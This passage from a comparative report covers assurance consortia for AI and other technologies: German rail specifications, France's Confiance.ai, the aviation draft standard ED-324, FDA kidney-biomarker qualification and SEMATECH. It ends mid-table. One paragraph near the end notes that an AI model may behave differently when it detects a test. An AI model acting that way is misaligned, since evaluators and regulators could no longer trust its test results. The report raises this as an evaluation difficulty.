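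The TÜV companies then assessed the concept and found the general approach plausible and comprehensible, with a reservation about its prototype stage. Siemens now knows that experienced assessors do not reject the approach outright, but the assessment is not an approval. The assessors had also worked on the project themselves. They had helped to search the existing standards, and TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* describes deriving test criteria as part of the company's job.

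### How the two specifications came about

DIN first told the partners which standards already existed, then looked with them for gaps that a new document could fill. It also held user meetings where outside experts discussed interim results. DIN's *Safe.trAIn* lists two resulting documents, both in English: DIN DKE SPEC 99002, on terminology for AI in railways (March 2025), and DIN DKE SPEC 99004, on specifying an ODD in rail (May 2025).

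The second specification is more substantial. It contains a taxonomy, a structured list of the conditions a driverless train may meet, such as weather, infrastructure and speed limits. An operator or manufacturer can use it to state which conditions a particular train must handle. Fraunhofer IKS and Siemens Mobility had developed the taxonomy for the project, borrowing from the car industry. Fraunhofer proposed the specification, helped write its business plan and chaired the working group. The group started from the project's taxonomy and discussed updated versions generated by Fraunhofer's software.

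DIN's fast-track rules required only a simple majority of the working group to pass each text. The resulting documents are voluntary, so a rail authority can ignore them. DIN and VDE's press release, *Putting safe AI on the rails* (VDE, 2025), calls them "standards", which overstates their status.

The path from research to document is easier to follow than in KI Absicherung. A project result became the first draft of a published text, and people from the project led the drafting. Accounts differ on who initiated the documents. Siemens Mobility reports that it initiated 99002 and Fraunhofer that it initiated 99004, while Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues (2026), in *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn*, credit VDE with initiating both.

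Fraunhofer, DIN and VDE also drafted a proposal for a third specification, which was never published. It would have set out a process for AI, safety and rail experts to choose the metrics for a safety case together. They dropped it because important partners lacked the resources and the project gave priority to other topics. Of the three specifications, this one would have dealt most directly with assurance. The two published specifications define vocabulary and describe surroundings, but neither specifies what result a detector must achieve. Having standards bodies in the consortium made it likely that some document would be published, but the partners still had to agree on the difficult content and find time to write it.

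### Did speed cost consensus?

Weiß and colleagues say that international experts from rail research and industry outside the project helped to revise the taxonomy, and that the work brought together several European efforts on the same subject. It took longer than planned, and Meller and colleagues give the feedback rounds on 99004 as the other reason for the project's three-month extension. These rounds suggest that the group wanted broader agreement than the quick majority the rules would have allowed.

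Neither account names the outside experts or gives the result of a vote, so it is unclear whether train operators, drivers' unions or safety authorities had a say. KAN, the German commission that objects to safety rules in fast-track documents, would have less reason to object here, because a glossary sets no level of acceptable risk. But a taxonomy can still do harm through what it omits. If it has no entry for low sun on wet rails, engineers who use it to check their test data will not notice that such scenes are missing.

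DIN reports that it has contacted the responsible German rail committees and says a presentation to CLC/TC 9X, the European committee for electrical and electronic railway applications, is planned. Fraunhofer has also shown 99004 to other standards groups, with the aim of a European or international standard. Neither organisation reports that a committee has adopted the text or started a standard based on it.

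The project's high-level architecture has been taken up more widely. Meller and colleagues write that it entered European standardisation and that R2DATO, a research project in the EU's rail programme, accepted it as a reference architecture. R2DATO's acceptance is not binding, and it probably owed more to Siemens Mobility, which was already an R2DATO member, than to the presence of DIN and VDE in the safe.trAIn consortium.

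## Confiance.ai: the French cross-industry programme

The German projects each served one industry, cars or trains. In France, aircraft makers, carmakers, energy firms and defence companies developed assurance methods in a single programme, Confiance.ai (*confiance* means trust). It started in January 2021 with 45 million euros for four years, according to a press release from the partners, *“Confiance.ai” programme* (2021). KI Absicherung had slightly less money for three years. Confiance.ai was the technology part of a *Grand Défi* ("grand challenge"), a type of public investment programme for disruptive technology. This one was meant to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The companies also contributed funds, and IRT SystemX, a French technology research institute, ran Confiance.ai.

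The press release lists more than 300 full-time equivalents. If that many people had worked on the programme for all four years, the budget would have been less than 40,000 euros per person per year, too little to employ an engineer, so the figure may be total person-years.

### Thirteen founders, few direct rivals

Nine of the 13 founders were companies: Air Liquide (industrial gases), Airbus, Atos and Sopra Steria (IT services), Naval Group (warships), Renault, Safran (aircraft engines), Thales (defence and aerospace electronics) and Valeo, the car supplier that was also in KI Absicherung. The other four were research organisations: CEA, Inria, SystemX and IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse. Eleven laboratories joined in 2021, mostly to supervise doctoral theses on open scientific problems. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) reports that the programme had nearly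 50 partners by March 2024.

Most of the nine companies did not compete with each other. Atos and Sopra Steria did, and Safran and Thales overlap in defence electronics, but Renault would not be harmed if Naval Group learned that Renault's weld inspection system struggles in poor light. Majewski found that direct competitors tend to outsource their joint research, which suggests that cooperation would be more open here than among German sensor makers.

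The partners still had reasons to withhold information from each other. Some were customers of others, and a supplier may not want a customer to see its weak points just before they negotiate a price. Defence companies also have to keep secrets that have nothing to do with competition.

Another drawback of the mixed membership was that companies with different products have less detail to agree on. A minimum detection rate for pedestrians, for example, is of no use to a company that counts gas bottles. KI Absicherung had a single test object, but Confiance.ai began with six: understanding camera scenes, inspecting welds, forecasting demand for liquid air, interpreting aerial photographs, visual inspection in factories, and collision avoidance for drones. The partners tested the methods within their own engineering systems. They therefore shared mainly procedures and general-purpose software,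 which were also the easiest things to give away.

### The method, the tools and the body of knowledge

The programme's main product is an "end-to-end" method, covering an AI component from the first idea to daily operation. A paper from the first year, *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), divides the work into six steps. The questions in the right-hand column are illustrative and use a weld-inspection system as the example.

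| Step | What the engineers would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Specifying the domain | Which welds, cameras and lighting must the system handle? |
| Data engineering | Do the images contain enough faulty welds, with correct labels? |
| Designing the algorithm | Which kind of network suits the task, and how will it signal doubt? |
| Implementation | Does the model give the same answers on the factory's computer as in the laboratory? |
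| Evaluation | How many faulty welds does it miss, and does that change in poor light? |
| Deployment | Who notices when a new camera or a new car model makes the old tests irrelevant? |

None of these questions is specific to cars, so one method could serve about seven industries. But each industry still decides what answer is good enough, so a naval engineer and a car engineer can follow the same six steps and need completely different evidence.

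By late 2025 the method included more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The association took over the results after the programme ended. SystemX sorts the components into nine groups. Several cover stages of a system's life, such as data management, evaluation and rollout, while others each cover a single property (robustness, explainability or uncertainty).

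One of the first 20 building blocks was a general-purpose tool for estimating how far a prediction might be off. Suppose a program forecasts that a customer will need 100 tonnes of liquid air next week, with 90% confidence that demand will fall between 90 and 110 tonnes. An engineer can check this by comparing many past forecasts with what customers actually ordered. If demand fell within the stated range only 75% of the time, the ranges are too narrow. The same check works for a distance measured by a drone, and the engineer needs to know very little about the model. But ranges that were right 90% of the time last year may be right less often this year if customers behave differently.

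In March 2024 the partners opened the method and the catalogue of components to outsiders on a public website, which they call the body of knowledge. They hoped their work would become a global de facto standard. SystemX also wanted the programme to preserve the technological lead of French companies, which seems to conflict with releasing a free method that also helps their foreign rivals. The hope of setting a standard may explain this, since companies that helped write the method would know it before anyone else.

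### Counting gas bottles in the snow

Air Liquide's bottle counter is the use case with the clearest path from problem to result. The company uses cameras and a neural network to count its bottles for stocktaking. The network had to keep counting reliably in rain and snow and at night, when it made more mistakes.

Air Liquide kept the network unchanged and added a stage before it to clean up the images. Software removed raindrops and snowflakes from each image, and a generative model turned night images into daytime ones. SystemX reports fewer counting errors on night shifts and precision above 98%.

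Leaving the counter unchanged has an advantage for assurance. Valeo's repeated-training experiment in KI Absicherung showed that a retrained network can make different mistakes even if its overall score stays the same. With the counter unchanged, Air Liquide could keep relying on its daytime tests, provided that the converted images resemble daytime ones. But the generative model is now part of the system and needs evidence of its own. It could remove a real bottle in a dark corner or add one that isn't there, and the counter couldn't detect either error.

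If SystemX means precision in the machine-learning sense, the share of detections that are correct, the 98% also doesn't account for bottles the system misses. For example, if a yard held 1,000 bottles and the system reported 900, of which 882 were real, its precision would be 98% but the stock count would be 10% too low. SystemX may instead be using the word loosely for the accuracy of the count, which would be a much better result. SystemX does not give the error rate before the change, a required minimum or the number of images tested. It also says that the system needed no additional learning, but credits part of the success to more complete training scenarios.

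Renault's weld inspection has more bearing on safety than bottle counting, because a bad weld can weaken a car's frame, while a miscounted bottle costs money but rarely hurts anyone. Renault had already shown that an AI system could do the inspection, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where a worker checked the welds, especially the critical ones. The partners therefore tested the system's robustness, explainability and monitoring, in what SystemX calls the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. SystemX published no scores and does not say whether the managers changed their minds.

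In a later public competition on the same kind of task, a large European carmaker, which the association does not name, supplied images of welds and chose the properties that mattered to it. The organisers combined these properties into one "trust score". Over a few months and more than a thousand submissions, the best score rose from 30 to 85.

Part of such a rise can be luck. If 1,000 equally good systems, each right about 90% of welds, were tested on 500 images and made their mistakes independently, the best would score about 94% by chance. This effect is far too small to explain a jump from 30 to 85, but it could account for the last few points, and a final test on fresh images would remove it. The combined score is a bigger problem, because two systems can both reach 85 when one is accurate but fails to recognise unfamiliar images and the other recognises them but is less accurate. A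 quality manager would want to see the separate scores before using either system on critical welds.

### What happened when the money ran out

The programme ended in September 2024, according to *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*, an article in the trade publication ActuIA. Research consortia often leave nobody responsible for their results, as happened with SMIRK's data. Confiance.ai's partners had started planning a foundation before the programme ended, and six of them (Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) led a one-year trial of the foundation with state support.

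The programme led to the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit founded in Brussels in September 2025. By November it had more than 30 members, including research laboratories in eight countries, certification firms and start-ups. The members share the cost of maintaining the tools, and the association also offers training and expert support. A working group contributes to ISO and to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

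The association publishes the method and tools under open-source licences. During the trial year it made about 30 open-source releases, in four quarterly batches. One tool can have several releases, so this figure does not show how many of the 50 tools are public. Neither SystemX nor the association lists what the members kept private. They most likely kept the companies' own images, trained models and detailed results of tests on their production lines, which were never general-purpose. An outsider can therefore run the tools but cannot repeat Renault's evaluation. The open weld competition partly makes up for this because it came with a dataset.

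According to IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026), the association was still maintaining the method and tools in June 2026, and SystemX had launched CSIA, a 48-month research project to extend them. CSIA covers generative AI and hybrid systems that combine neural networks with physical models or logical rules. Its ten or so use cases include a chatbot for searching past flight data, a tool that helps air traffic controllers assign runways, and a system that plans ships' routes. The project will also adapt the method to the EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems SystemX expects to apply from August 2027.

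Of the nine founding companies, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales are in CSIA. Airbus, Renault, Valeo, Air Liquide and Atos are not, although the project is open to new partners. The remaining founders are mostly in defence and aerospace, so the work is less cross-industry than it was. Carmakers may have found other projects more useful. Valeo, for example, is working on Safe AI Engineering in Germany, which uses ISO/PAS 8800 as a common reference, and a general method offers it less.

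The association says the tools have been validated on a dozen industrial use cases, but the partners ran these themselves. Downloads and memberships show interest in the tools. An assessor accepting a safety case built with the method would be stronger evidence, but neither SystemX nor the association reports that this has happened.

### From Toulouse to the aviation committee

Aviation had its own route from research to standards, which began before Confiance.ai. DEEL, a French-Canadian research project on dependable and explainable machine learning, brought together aerospace and other companies in Toulouse and Quebec. Its working group on certification published a white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, in March 2021. One obstacle the group identified to certifying systems that learn from data was specifiability. Certification starts from complete requirements, but engineers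 often use machine learning because nobody can write down complete requirements for the task. IRT Saint Exupéry, which hosted DEEL, was also a founder of Confiance.ai, and the founders' 2021 press release names DEEL among the programmes they could rely on.

A joint committee of EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and the American-based SAE International was working on the same problem. EUROCAE set up its group, WG-114, in June 2019, and the group works with SAE's Committee G-34. The joint committee's first document, a "statement of concerns", came out on 30 April 2021, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE and EUROCAE's slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator. It appeared weeks after the DEEL paper, so neither finished text can have been the starting point for the other, though the people writing them may well have talked.

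The committee's main concern was traceability. In ordinary aircraft software, every piece of code can be traced to a requirement that a person wrote, and another person can check the connection. A neural network's detailed design consists of numbers computed during training, and no one can trace an individual number to the requirement it fulfils.

The committee has produced a draft standard, numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. It separates the learned part of a system, called the machine learning constituent, from the rest. The constituent contains one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Existing aviation standards apply to everything else in the system. For the constituent, developers must meet objectives for the data, the training and the finished model, which become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse.

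The first edition of ED-324 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E, depending on how much harm a failure could do. ED-324 can be used only up to level C, with matching limits for air traffic systems. Manufacturers therefore cannot use it for a function whose failure could crash a large passenger aircraft, because that function needs level A. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains, in its account of another working group, that level C can be enough in many small aircraft even when a failure would be catastrophic. This limit could therefore allow machine learning to do a more dangerous job in a light aircraft than in an airliner.

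In its slides, the committee equates machine learning safety with meeting set performance thresholds, and derives performance requirements from the whole system. This suggests that manufacturers will have to choose and justify their own thresholds, as they do under ISO/PAS 8800.

The chairs of WG-114 come from Airbus and Thales, two of Confiance.ai's founding companies. As with Simon Burton and the road standard, this overlap makes an exchange of ideas likely but does not show which ideas were exchanged. At present the research follows the standard at least as much as it leads it, since CSIA plans to align its method with what the EUROCAE and SAE groups produce.

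### A standard that keeps slipping

ED-324 is late, and its target date has moved three times since the middle of 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a research paper that cites it, recorded the same status on 2 October.

| Source of the date | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| EUROCAE's web page, mid-2025 | 31 December 2025 |
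| Committee slides, August 2025 | June 2026 |
| EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| EUROCAE's web page, October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

EUROCAE gives no explicit reason, but the most plausible one is the number of comments. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800, which would take 45 weeks to resolve at 40 a week. Before the committee had finished, EUROCAE opened the draft to the whole industry from 1 August to mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025) and received extensive comments of its own. SAE then planned a second ballot for March 2026. Both organisations have to approve the same text under separate procedures, so a change that satisfies one set of reviewers can reopen a point for the other.

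The document's title has become more modest. In the summer of 2025 EUROCAE called the document a "process standard" for the "certification approval" of products using AI. The title now refers to "development and assurance considerations" for systems using machine learning. The worked examples, which would show a manufacturer how to apply the text, have also been delayed, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

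This committee is slow, but it has a closer connection to a regulator than any of the German projects. It wants authorities to recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance, an accepted method of showing that a product meets the rules. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and EUROCAE reports that they already refer to the draft of ED-324. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that it is also developing its own guidance, with a new proposed version out in June 2026. Manufacturers can therefore work from drafts while they wait, but they risk building their evidence around a text that may still change.

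EASA proposed an earlier EUROCAE document as a means of compliance about ten months after its publication. That document, written by a different working group, gives guidance on testing the endurance of electric and hybrid engines. If ED-324 is published at the end of 2026 and follows the same timeline, EASA would propose it as a means of compliance in autumn 2027.

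## The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium: drug companies and regulators

Merck, Novartis and other competing drug companies pooled their work on early signs of kidney damage in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC). In 2008, the American and European drug agencies formally accepted seven of the resulting tests for any company to use for a stated purpose. None of the road, rail and aviation projects so far has ended with a regulator formally accepting the partners' method.

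### Tests that only their owners had checked

Before a company tests a new drug in people, it tests it in animals and looks for organ damage. The Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) cites unpublished Merck findings that kidney injury was the second most common reason for dropping a drug, after liver damage.

Pathologists can examine an animal's kidney under a microscope, but doctors mostly monitor people's kidneys with two blood tests, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN), which measure waste products that a healthy kidney removes. Both levels rise late, because the kidney has enough spare capacity that much of it can fail before waste builds up. A company that sees kidney damage in rats has no good way to watch for it in volunteers, and often gives up on the drug even though people might have tolerated it. The HIV drug efavirenz,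 for example, kills kidney cells in rats but not in monkeys or humans.

Several companies had developed more sensitive markers, substances in urine or blood whose level changes when an organ is injured. But their methods differed, and nobody had validated them independently, according to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*. Regulators didn't know which to prefer. The Institute of Medicine also saw "many disincentives" to trying an unaccepted marker in a study that a company would have to submit to regulators. One is presumably that if the marker rose for no known reason, the company would face a question about the drug that it couldn't answer.

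### How much the rivals tested for each other

The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit in Tucson, Arizona, runs the consortium. Its kidney group started in 2006 with 16 companies, academic advisers and both drug agencies. *Renal biomarker qualification submission* (Dieterle, Sistare and Goodsaid, 2010) describes the application to the agencies. Staff from Pfizer, Sanofi-Aventis, GlaxoSmithKline, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly helped write the paper.

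Two members, Merck and Novartis, did most of the laboratory work. They found the markers, tested them and shared the findings with the other members for further study, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. PharmaTimes' *EMEA, FDA jointly qualify renal biomarkers* reports that Novartis had also spent two years on a joint research agreement with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The consortium considered 22 markers, decided that many had too little supporting data, and submitted seven in a single application to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency.

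There was less cross-testing than this arrangement suggests. Only one of the seven new markers, kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), has data from Merck, Novartis and the FDA's own laboratory. KIM-1 is a protein that injured kidney cells shed into the urine. Each of the other six markers has data from only one company.

The three sites got similar results for KIM-1. To keep false alarms to no more than 5%, the threshold had to be 1.87 times the marker's normal level at Novartis, 1.88 at Merck and 1.77 at the FDA, even though Novartis used a different strain of rat. No company could have produced this evidence alone. However, the two companies never measured the same samples, and both relied on the same Harvard researcher's group for the KIM-1 test or its key ingredients, so a flaw in what the group supplied could have affected both companies' results.

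### Rats, poisons and urine

The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) reports 43 rat studies: 20 by Merck, 19 by Novartis and 4 by the FDA. They lasted up to three weeks, with three to six animals in each group. Some rats received substances known to damage kidneys, while others received substances that don't, to test whether the markers would give false alarms. All three sites used two drugs that harm the kidneys, the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin. Pathologists graded the damage from 0 to 5 in a slice of each rat's kidney.

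The companies used a measure called the area under the curve to compare the markers with the older blood tests. It is the chance that a marker ranks a randomly chosen rat with kidney damage as worse than a randomly chosen rat without it. A perfect marker scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows Novartis's results for damage to the glomeruli, which filter the blood, and to the tubules, which process the filtered fluid.

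| Damage seen in the tissue | New urine markers | Creatinine | BUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubules (135 of 739 rats) | KIM-1 0.89; clusterin 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Glomeruli (41 of 739 rats) | Cystatin C 0.90; β2-microglobulin 0.89; total protein 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Ranking by KIM-1 put a pair of rats in the wrong order 11% of the time, compared with 28% for creatinine. In Merck's studies, KIM-1 and albumin performed better than both blood tests. The seventh marker, trefoil factor-3, did not outperform the blood tests but added information when combined with them.

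The FDA's review team asked whether the new markers were better only at detecting severe damage. Merck and Novartis repeated the analysis without the worst cases, and the markers still performed better. The team also noticed that at the highest dose of mercury, KIM-1 rose less than creatinine even though tissue damage had reached the top of the scale, perhaps because dying cells had stopped making the protein. A badly damaged kidney could therefore produce only a moderate KIM-1 reading, which is a good reason to keep the older tests.

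### Disputes over the tissue slides

The companies and the FDA agreed on tissue examination as the standard but argued about how to use it. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) gives the FDA's account. Some poisoned rats had raised markers but healthy-looking tissue. The consortium wanted to leave all poisoned rats with healthy-looking tissue out of the analysis. It argued that the marker might be detecting damage that was not yet visible or that the single tissue slice had missed. The FDA's team replied that nobody had shown this and counted the raised markers as false alarms. The figures in the table follow the FDA's stricter rule.

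A more serious problem was that the pathologists knew which rats received which dose. This is normal in drug studies, because it helps pathologists notice subtle effects. But in a study of a marker, it can make the marker look more accurate than it is, since a pathologist who expects damage is more likely to find it. The FDA proposed that Merck and Novartis swap slides and grade each other's. The consortium instead hired an outside pathologist, who re-examined 256 slides from the cisplatin and gentamicin studies.

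He and Novartis disagreed about whether the kidney was injured at all in 42% of the Novartis animals. He found damage, nearly always of the mildest grade, in 53 of 57 rats that Novartis had graded as undamaged. He had used his own grading scale instead of the consortium's, and his reading was not properly blind because nobody had shuffled or relabelled the Novartis slides.

With his grades, KIM-1's score on these Novartis slides fell from 0.95 to 0.82 (excluding the disputed rats), while creatinine's fell only from 0.66 to 0.62, so KIM-1 was still clearly better, but by a smaller margin. On the Merck slides, albumin no longer had a clear advantage over the blood tests. The FDA concluded that pathologists in future studies should not know the marker results and ideally not the doses either. The swap it had proposed, which would have been the most direct test of one rival by another, never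 took place.

### What the agencies accepted

Both agencies accepted all seven markers in 2008. The European committee took about ten months from the first submission in June 2007. The agencies accepted the markers for a narrow purpose, which the FDA calls the context of use. Companies may choose to use them, alongside the blood tests and tissue examination, to detect sudden drug-induced kidney injury in rats.

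The agencies did not qualify the markers for monitoring people because the data did not adequately show whether marker levels follow an injury as it develops and heals. A doctor needs to know this when deciding whether to stop a drug. Companies could still propose using the markers in a trial, and the agencies would decide case by case.

This permission was modest, but it mattered commercially. C-Path quotes the FDA's later decision on human kidney markers, which lets companies use them "without the need to resubmit the biomarker information". A company that relies on a qualified marker therefore has to defend only its drug.

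### Ten years to the first human test

Moving from rats to people took another decade. In October 2018 the FDA qualified a combined score from six urine markers, its first qualification of a safety marker for clinical trials, according to BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018). Companies may use the score in early trials with healthy volunteers when they already suspect that a drug harms the kidneys. It applies to groups of volunteers on the same dose, not to individuals. According to an FDA document, the score is needed because healthy volunteers gain nothing from a trial, but keeping their doses far below the harmful level may mean never testing a dose that works.

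| Marker | Progress at the FDA | Time for the last completed step |
|---|---|---|
| Six-marker kidney score for healthy volunteers | Submitted July 2015, qualified October 2018 | 39 months |
| GLDH, a liver enzyme, for people whose muscle damage confuses the usual liver tests | Plan accepted July 2020, full data received December 2023, qualified November 2025 | 23 months |
| Kidney panel for people with normal kidney function | Plan submitted September 2022, accepted December 2024; full data still to come | 26 months |

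The dates come from FDA's *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission*, C-Path (2020), FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) and C-Path's page. According to C-Path, GLDH took more than ten years to get from first study to qualification.

Part of the delay in people is probably because researchers can't routinely examine kidney tissue under a microscope, as they can in animals. Taking tissue from volunteers just to check a marker would be unethical, so researchers often have to compare new markers with creatinine, the test they want to improve on. If a new marker rises and creatinine doesn't, the marker may have detected an early injury or given a false alarm, and researchers can't tell which from the comparison.

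It is hard to say how widely companies use the markers. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, an account of a parallel consortium, describes the urinary kidney markers as routine in safety assessment across the industry, but HESI helped develop such markers. Their use in human trials is clearly less settled. Ravindra, Fader and colleagues (2024) describe using the six-marker panel with two Pfizer drugs that had injured rats' kidneys, in an early trial of one and a mid-stage trial of the other. The mid-stage trial went beyond the use the FDA qualified. C-Path's *International 2022 Drug-induced Kidney Injury Biomarker Workshop Proceedings* (2025) concludes that broad use still depends on companies sharing more trial data, partly to establish which levels should cause concern.

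The consortium has also shrunk. C-Path now lists five member companies, including Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, but not Novartis. Most companies may have already gotten what they wanted from the kidney work. Over the years, members have contributed more than 90 animal studies and more than ten clinical studies.

### Why this consortium got a decision

The tissue slides gave the companies and the agencies physical evidence that they could all examine. Two pathologists could disagree over faint inflammation, but neither would overlook widespread cell death in a kidney. HESI also used tissue slides as the standard for its own kidney markers, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion ILSI/HESI Submission of Novel Renal Biomarkers for Toxicity*.

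Results from several laboratories also helped, but cross-testing can explain only part of the outcome, because the agencies accepted six markers that only one company had tested. The limited scope of the request probably mattered more. If a new marker misses an injury in a rat, the pathologist will still see it, so the agencies could accept imperfect evidence at little risk. Blank and colleagues at the FDA describe qualification as something to extend step by step as data accumulate.

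The FDA also had a pilot procedure. A company or consortium proposed a marker and a use for it. A review team decided whether to go further, met the applicants to identify gaps in the data, and then carried out a full review. The consortium made eight further submissions in reply to requests for more data, including results for individual animals and checks on whether metals in the urine interfered with the tests. The road projects had nobody who could request missing evidence and then give a binding answer.

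However, the FDA was not fully independent of the consortium. Its laboratory supplied some of the KIM-1 data, a senior official had called the consortium a "shining example" at its launch, and members of the review team later co-wrote an account of the process with company scientists. Even so, the published review lists the weaknesses of the data at length, which makes the decision easier to trust.

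### How far the comparison with AI goes

People can check whether an image contains a pedestrian, which gives pedestrian detectors a reference similar to a tissue slide. KI Absicherung's faulty labels show that this reference needs checking too. General-purpose AI models are harder to test because reviewers may disagree about whether an answer is manipulative, and nobody can inspect a model for an intention to deceive as reliably as a pathologist can find dead cells.

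Researchers can partly get around this by building in a fault on purpose, much as Merck and Novartis gave rats known poisons. KI Absicherung planned such a test with deliberately defective networks. This approach has the same weakness the FDA found in the rat data, where success with a few known poisons was limited evidence about unfamiliar ones. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem toxicologists don't have.

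The other difference is how quickly the thing being tested changes. A rat's kidney works the same way now as in 2008, so the old evidence still counts. Some frontier labs have begun to test one another's models, but frontier labs replace their models within months. If a review took as long as the last step for GLDH, several models would be replaced before it finished.

Qualification could still be useful, because the agencies qualified markers rather than individual drugs, and companies have since used those markers on drugs that did not exist in 2008. An AI regulator could likewise qualify a test method and let labs apply it to new models, but it would need evidence that the method still works after the model changes. The FDA's guidance on laboratory tests offers a possible approach, under which a partial validation is enough when a test moves to another laboratory or another type of sample.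 For AI, someone would first have to establish which changes to a model are small enough for a partial validation.

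## SEMATECH and the economics of shared research

Governments paid part of the cost of most of the consortia described so far, on the assumption that rivals would otherwise do too little of this research. Economists have tested that assumption most closely on SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' consortium. SEMATECH focused on manufacturing, not safety, but its members ended up sharing mainly ways to test and compare equipment, which is close to assurance work.

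### From production lines to equipment tests

In the 1980s Japanese chipmakers overtook their American competitors. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) that Japanese factories got 98% of their wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, through production intact, while American factories got 80–90% through. In August 1987 a group of US companies that included Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments founded SEMATECH, which soon had 14 members. The Defense Department did not want weapons to depend on foreign chips, so it paid about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year.

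*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each SEMATECH member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. About 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies and stayed in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months.

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in its own factory, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The factory would have two production lines, one using memory-chip technology from IBM and the other technology from AT&T. Moore says the lines cost a lot and achieved little. Some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. The members also found they could not improve manufacturing much without running a factory at full volume.

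In 1989 SEMATECH shifted its focus to the companies that supply chipmakers with machines and materials. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, attribute the change mainly to members' unwillingness to share the production processes on which their market success depended. These processes help determine how many chips work and what each one costs. But members bought their machines from outside suppliers, so they could study how often a machine broke down without revealing much about their own chips. GAO gives another reason. An internal study had found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from US suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival. Both explanations are probably true.

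By 1991 SEMATECH was spending about 48% of its budget on outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers. It developed common methods for evaluating equipment, helped suppliers make their equipment more reliable, and began work on industry-wide standards for computer-controlled factories. It also developed a cost-of-ownership model, which spreads the full cost of a machine over the wafers it actually processes. Suppose two machines could each process 100,000 wafers a year running nonstop. One costs $600,000 a year and works 60% of the time, so each wafer costs $10. The other costs $800,000 a year and works 90% of the time, so each wafer costs about $8.90. Rivals can agree on this calculation without disclosing what they make on the machines.

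The new agenda moved the secrecy problem to the suppliers, who feared their designs would leak to one another. Most equipment projects therefore took place at the suppliers' own sites, and the suppliers generally kept the intellectual property. LSI Logic and Micron left the consortium in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH now gave cash to equipment makers instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

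Federal funding ended in 1996, after a total of about $850 million. According to Moore, the industry decided not to ask for more. Flamm and Wang point out in *SEMATECH Revisited* that members then paid more than before. Many of them must therefore have thought the consortium was worth the money. A subsidiary founded in 1995, with European, Korean and Taiwanese members, did even less joint development. It tested machines for a new, larger wafer and left suppliers to pay for designing the machines. Its members and a parallel Japanese consortium agreed to accept only two systems for carrying these wafers, compared with ten for the previous size.

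### When cooperation leads to more research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model of such arrangements. Two firms sell the same product. They first choose how much research to do, x₁ and x₂, and then how much to produce, q₁ and q₂. The price is *a* − (q₁ + q₂). Firm 1's cost per unit is c − x₁ − βx₂ and firm 2's is c − x₂ − βx₁, where β measures how much each firm benefits from the other's research.

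The spillover β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, research that cuts a firm's own unit cost by a dollar also cuts its rival's by 80 cents, at no cost to the rival. A firm spends γx²/2 on research to cut its own unit cost by x, so each further dollar of reduction costs more than the last.

To solve the model, one starts with the second stage. Once the research is done, each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces, which leads to

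q₁ = [(a − c) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3

Firm 1's profit is then q₁² − γx₁²/2. If the firms act alone, each chooses the research that maximises its own profit. If they cooperate, they choose the research that maximises their combined profit, but they still compete in output. Research per firm is

- alone: x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- jointly: x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5γ − (1 + β)²]

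If a − c = 10 and γ = 4, then 4.5γ = 18. With β = 0.8, a firm acting alone does 12 / (18 − 2.16) = 0.76 units of research, and a cooperating firm does 18 / (18 − 3.24) = 1.22.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, alone | Research per firm, jointly | Total output, alone | Total output, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
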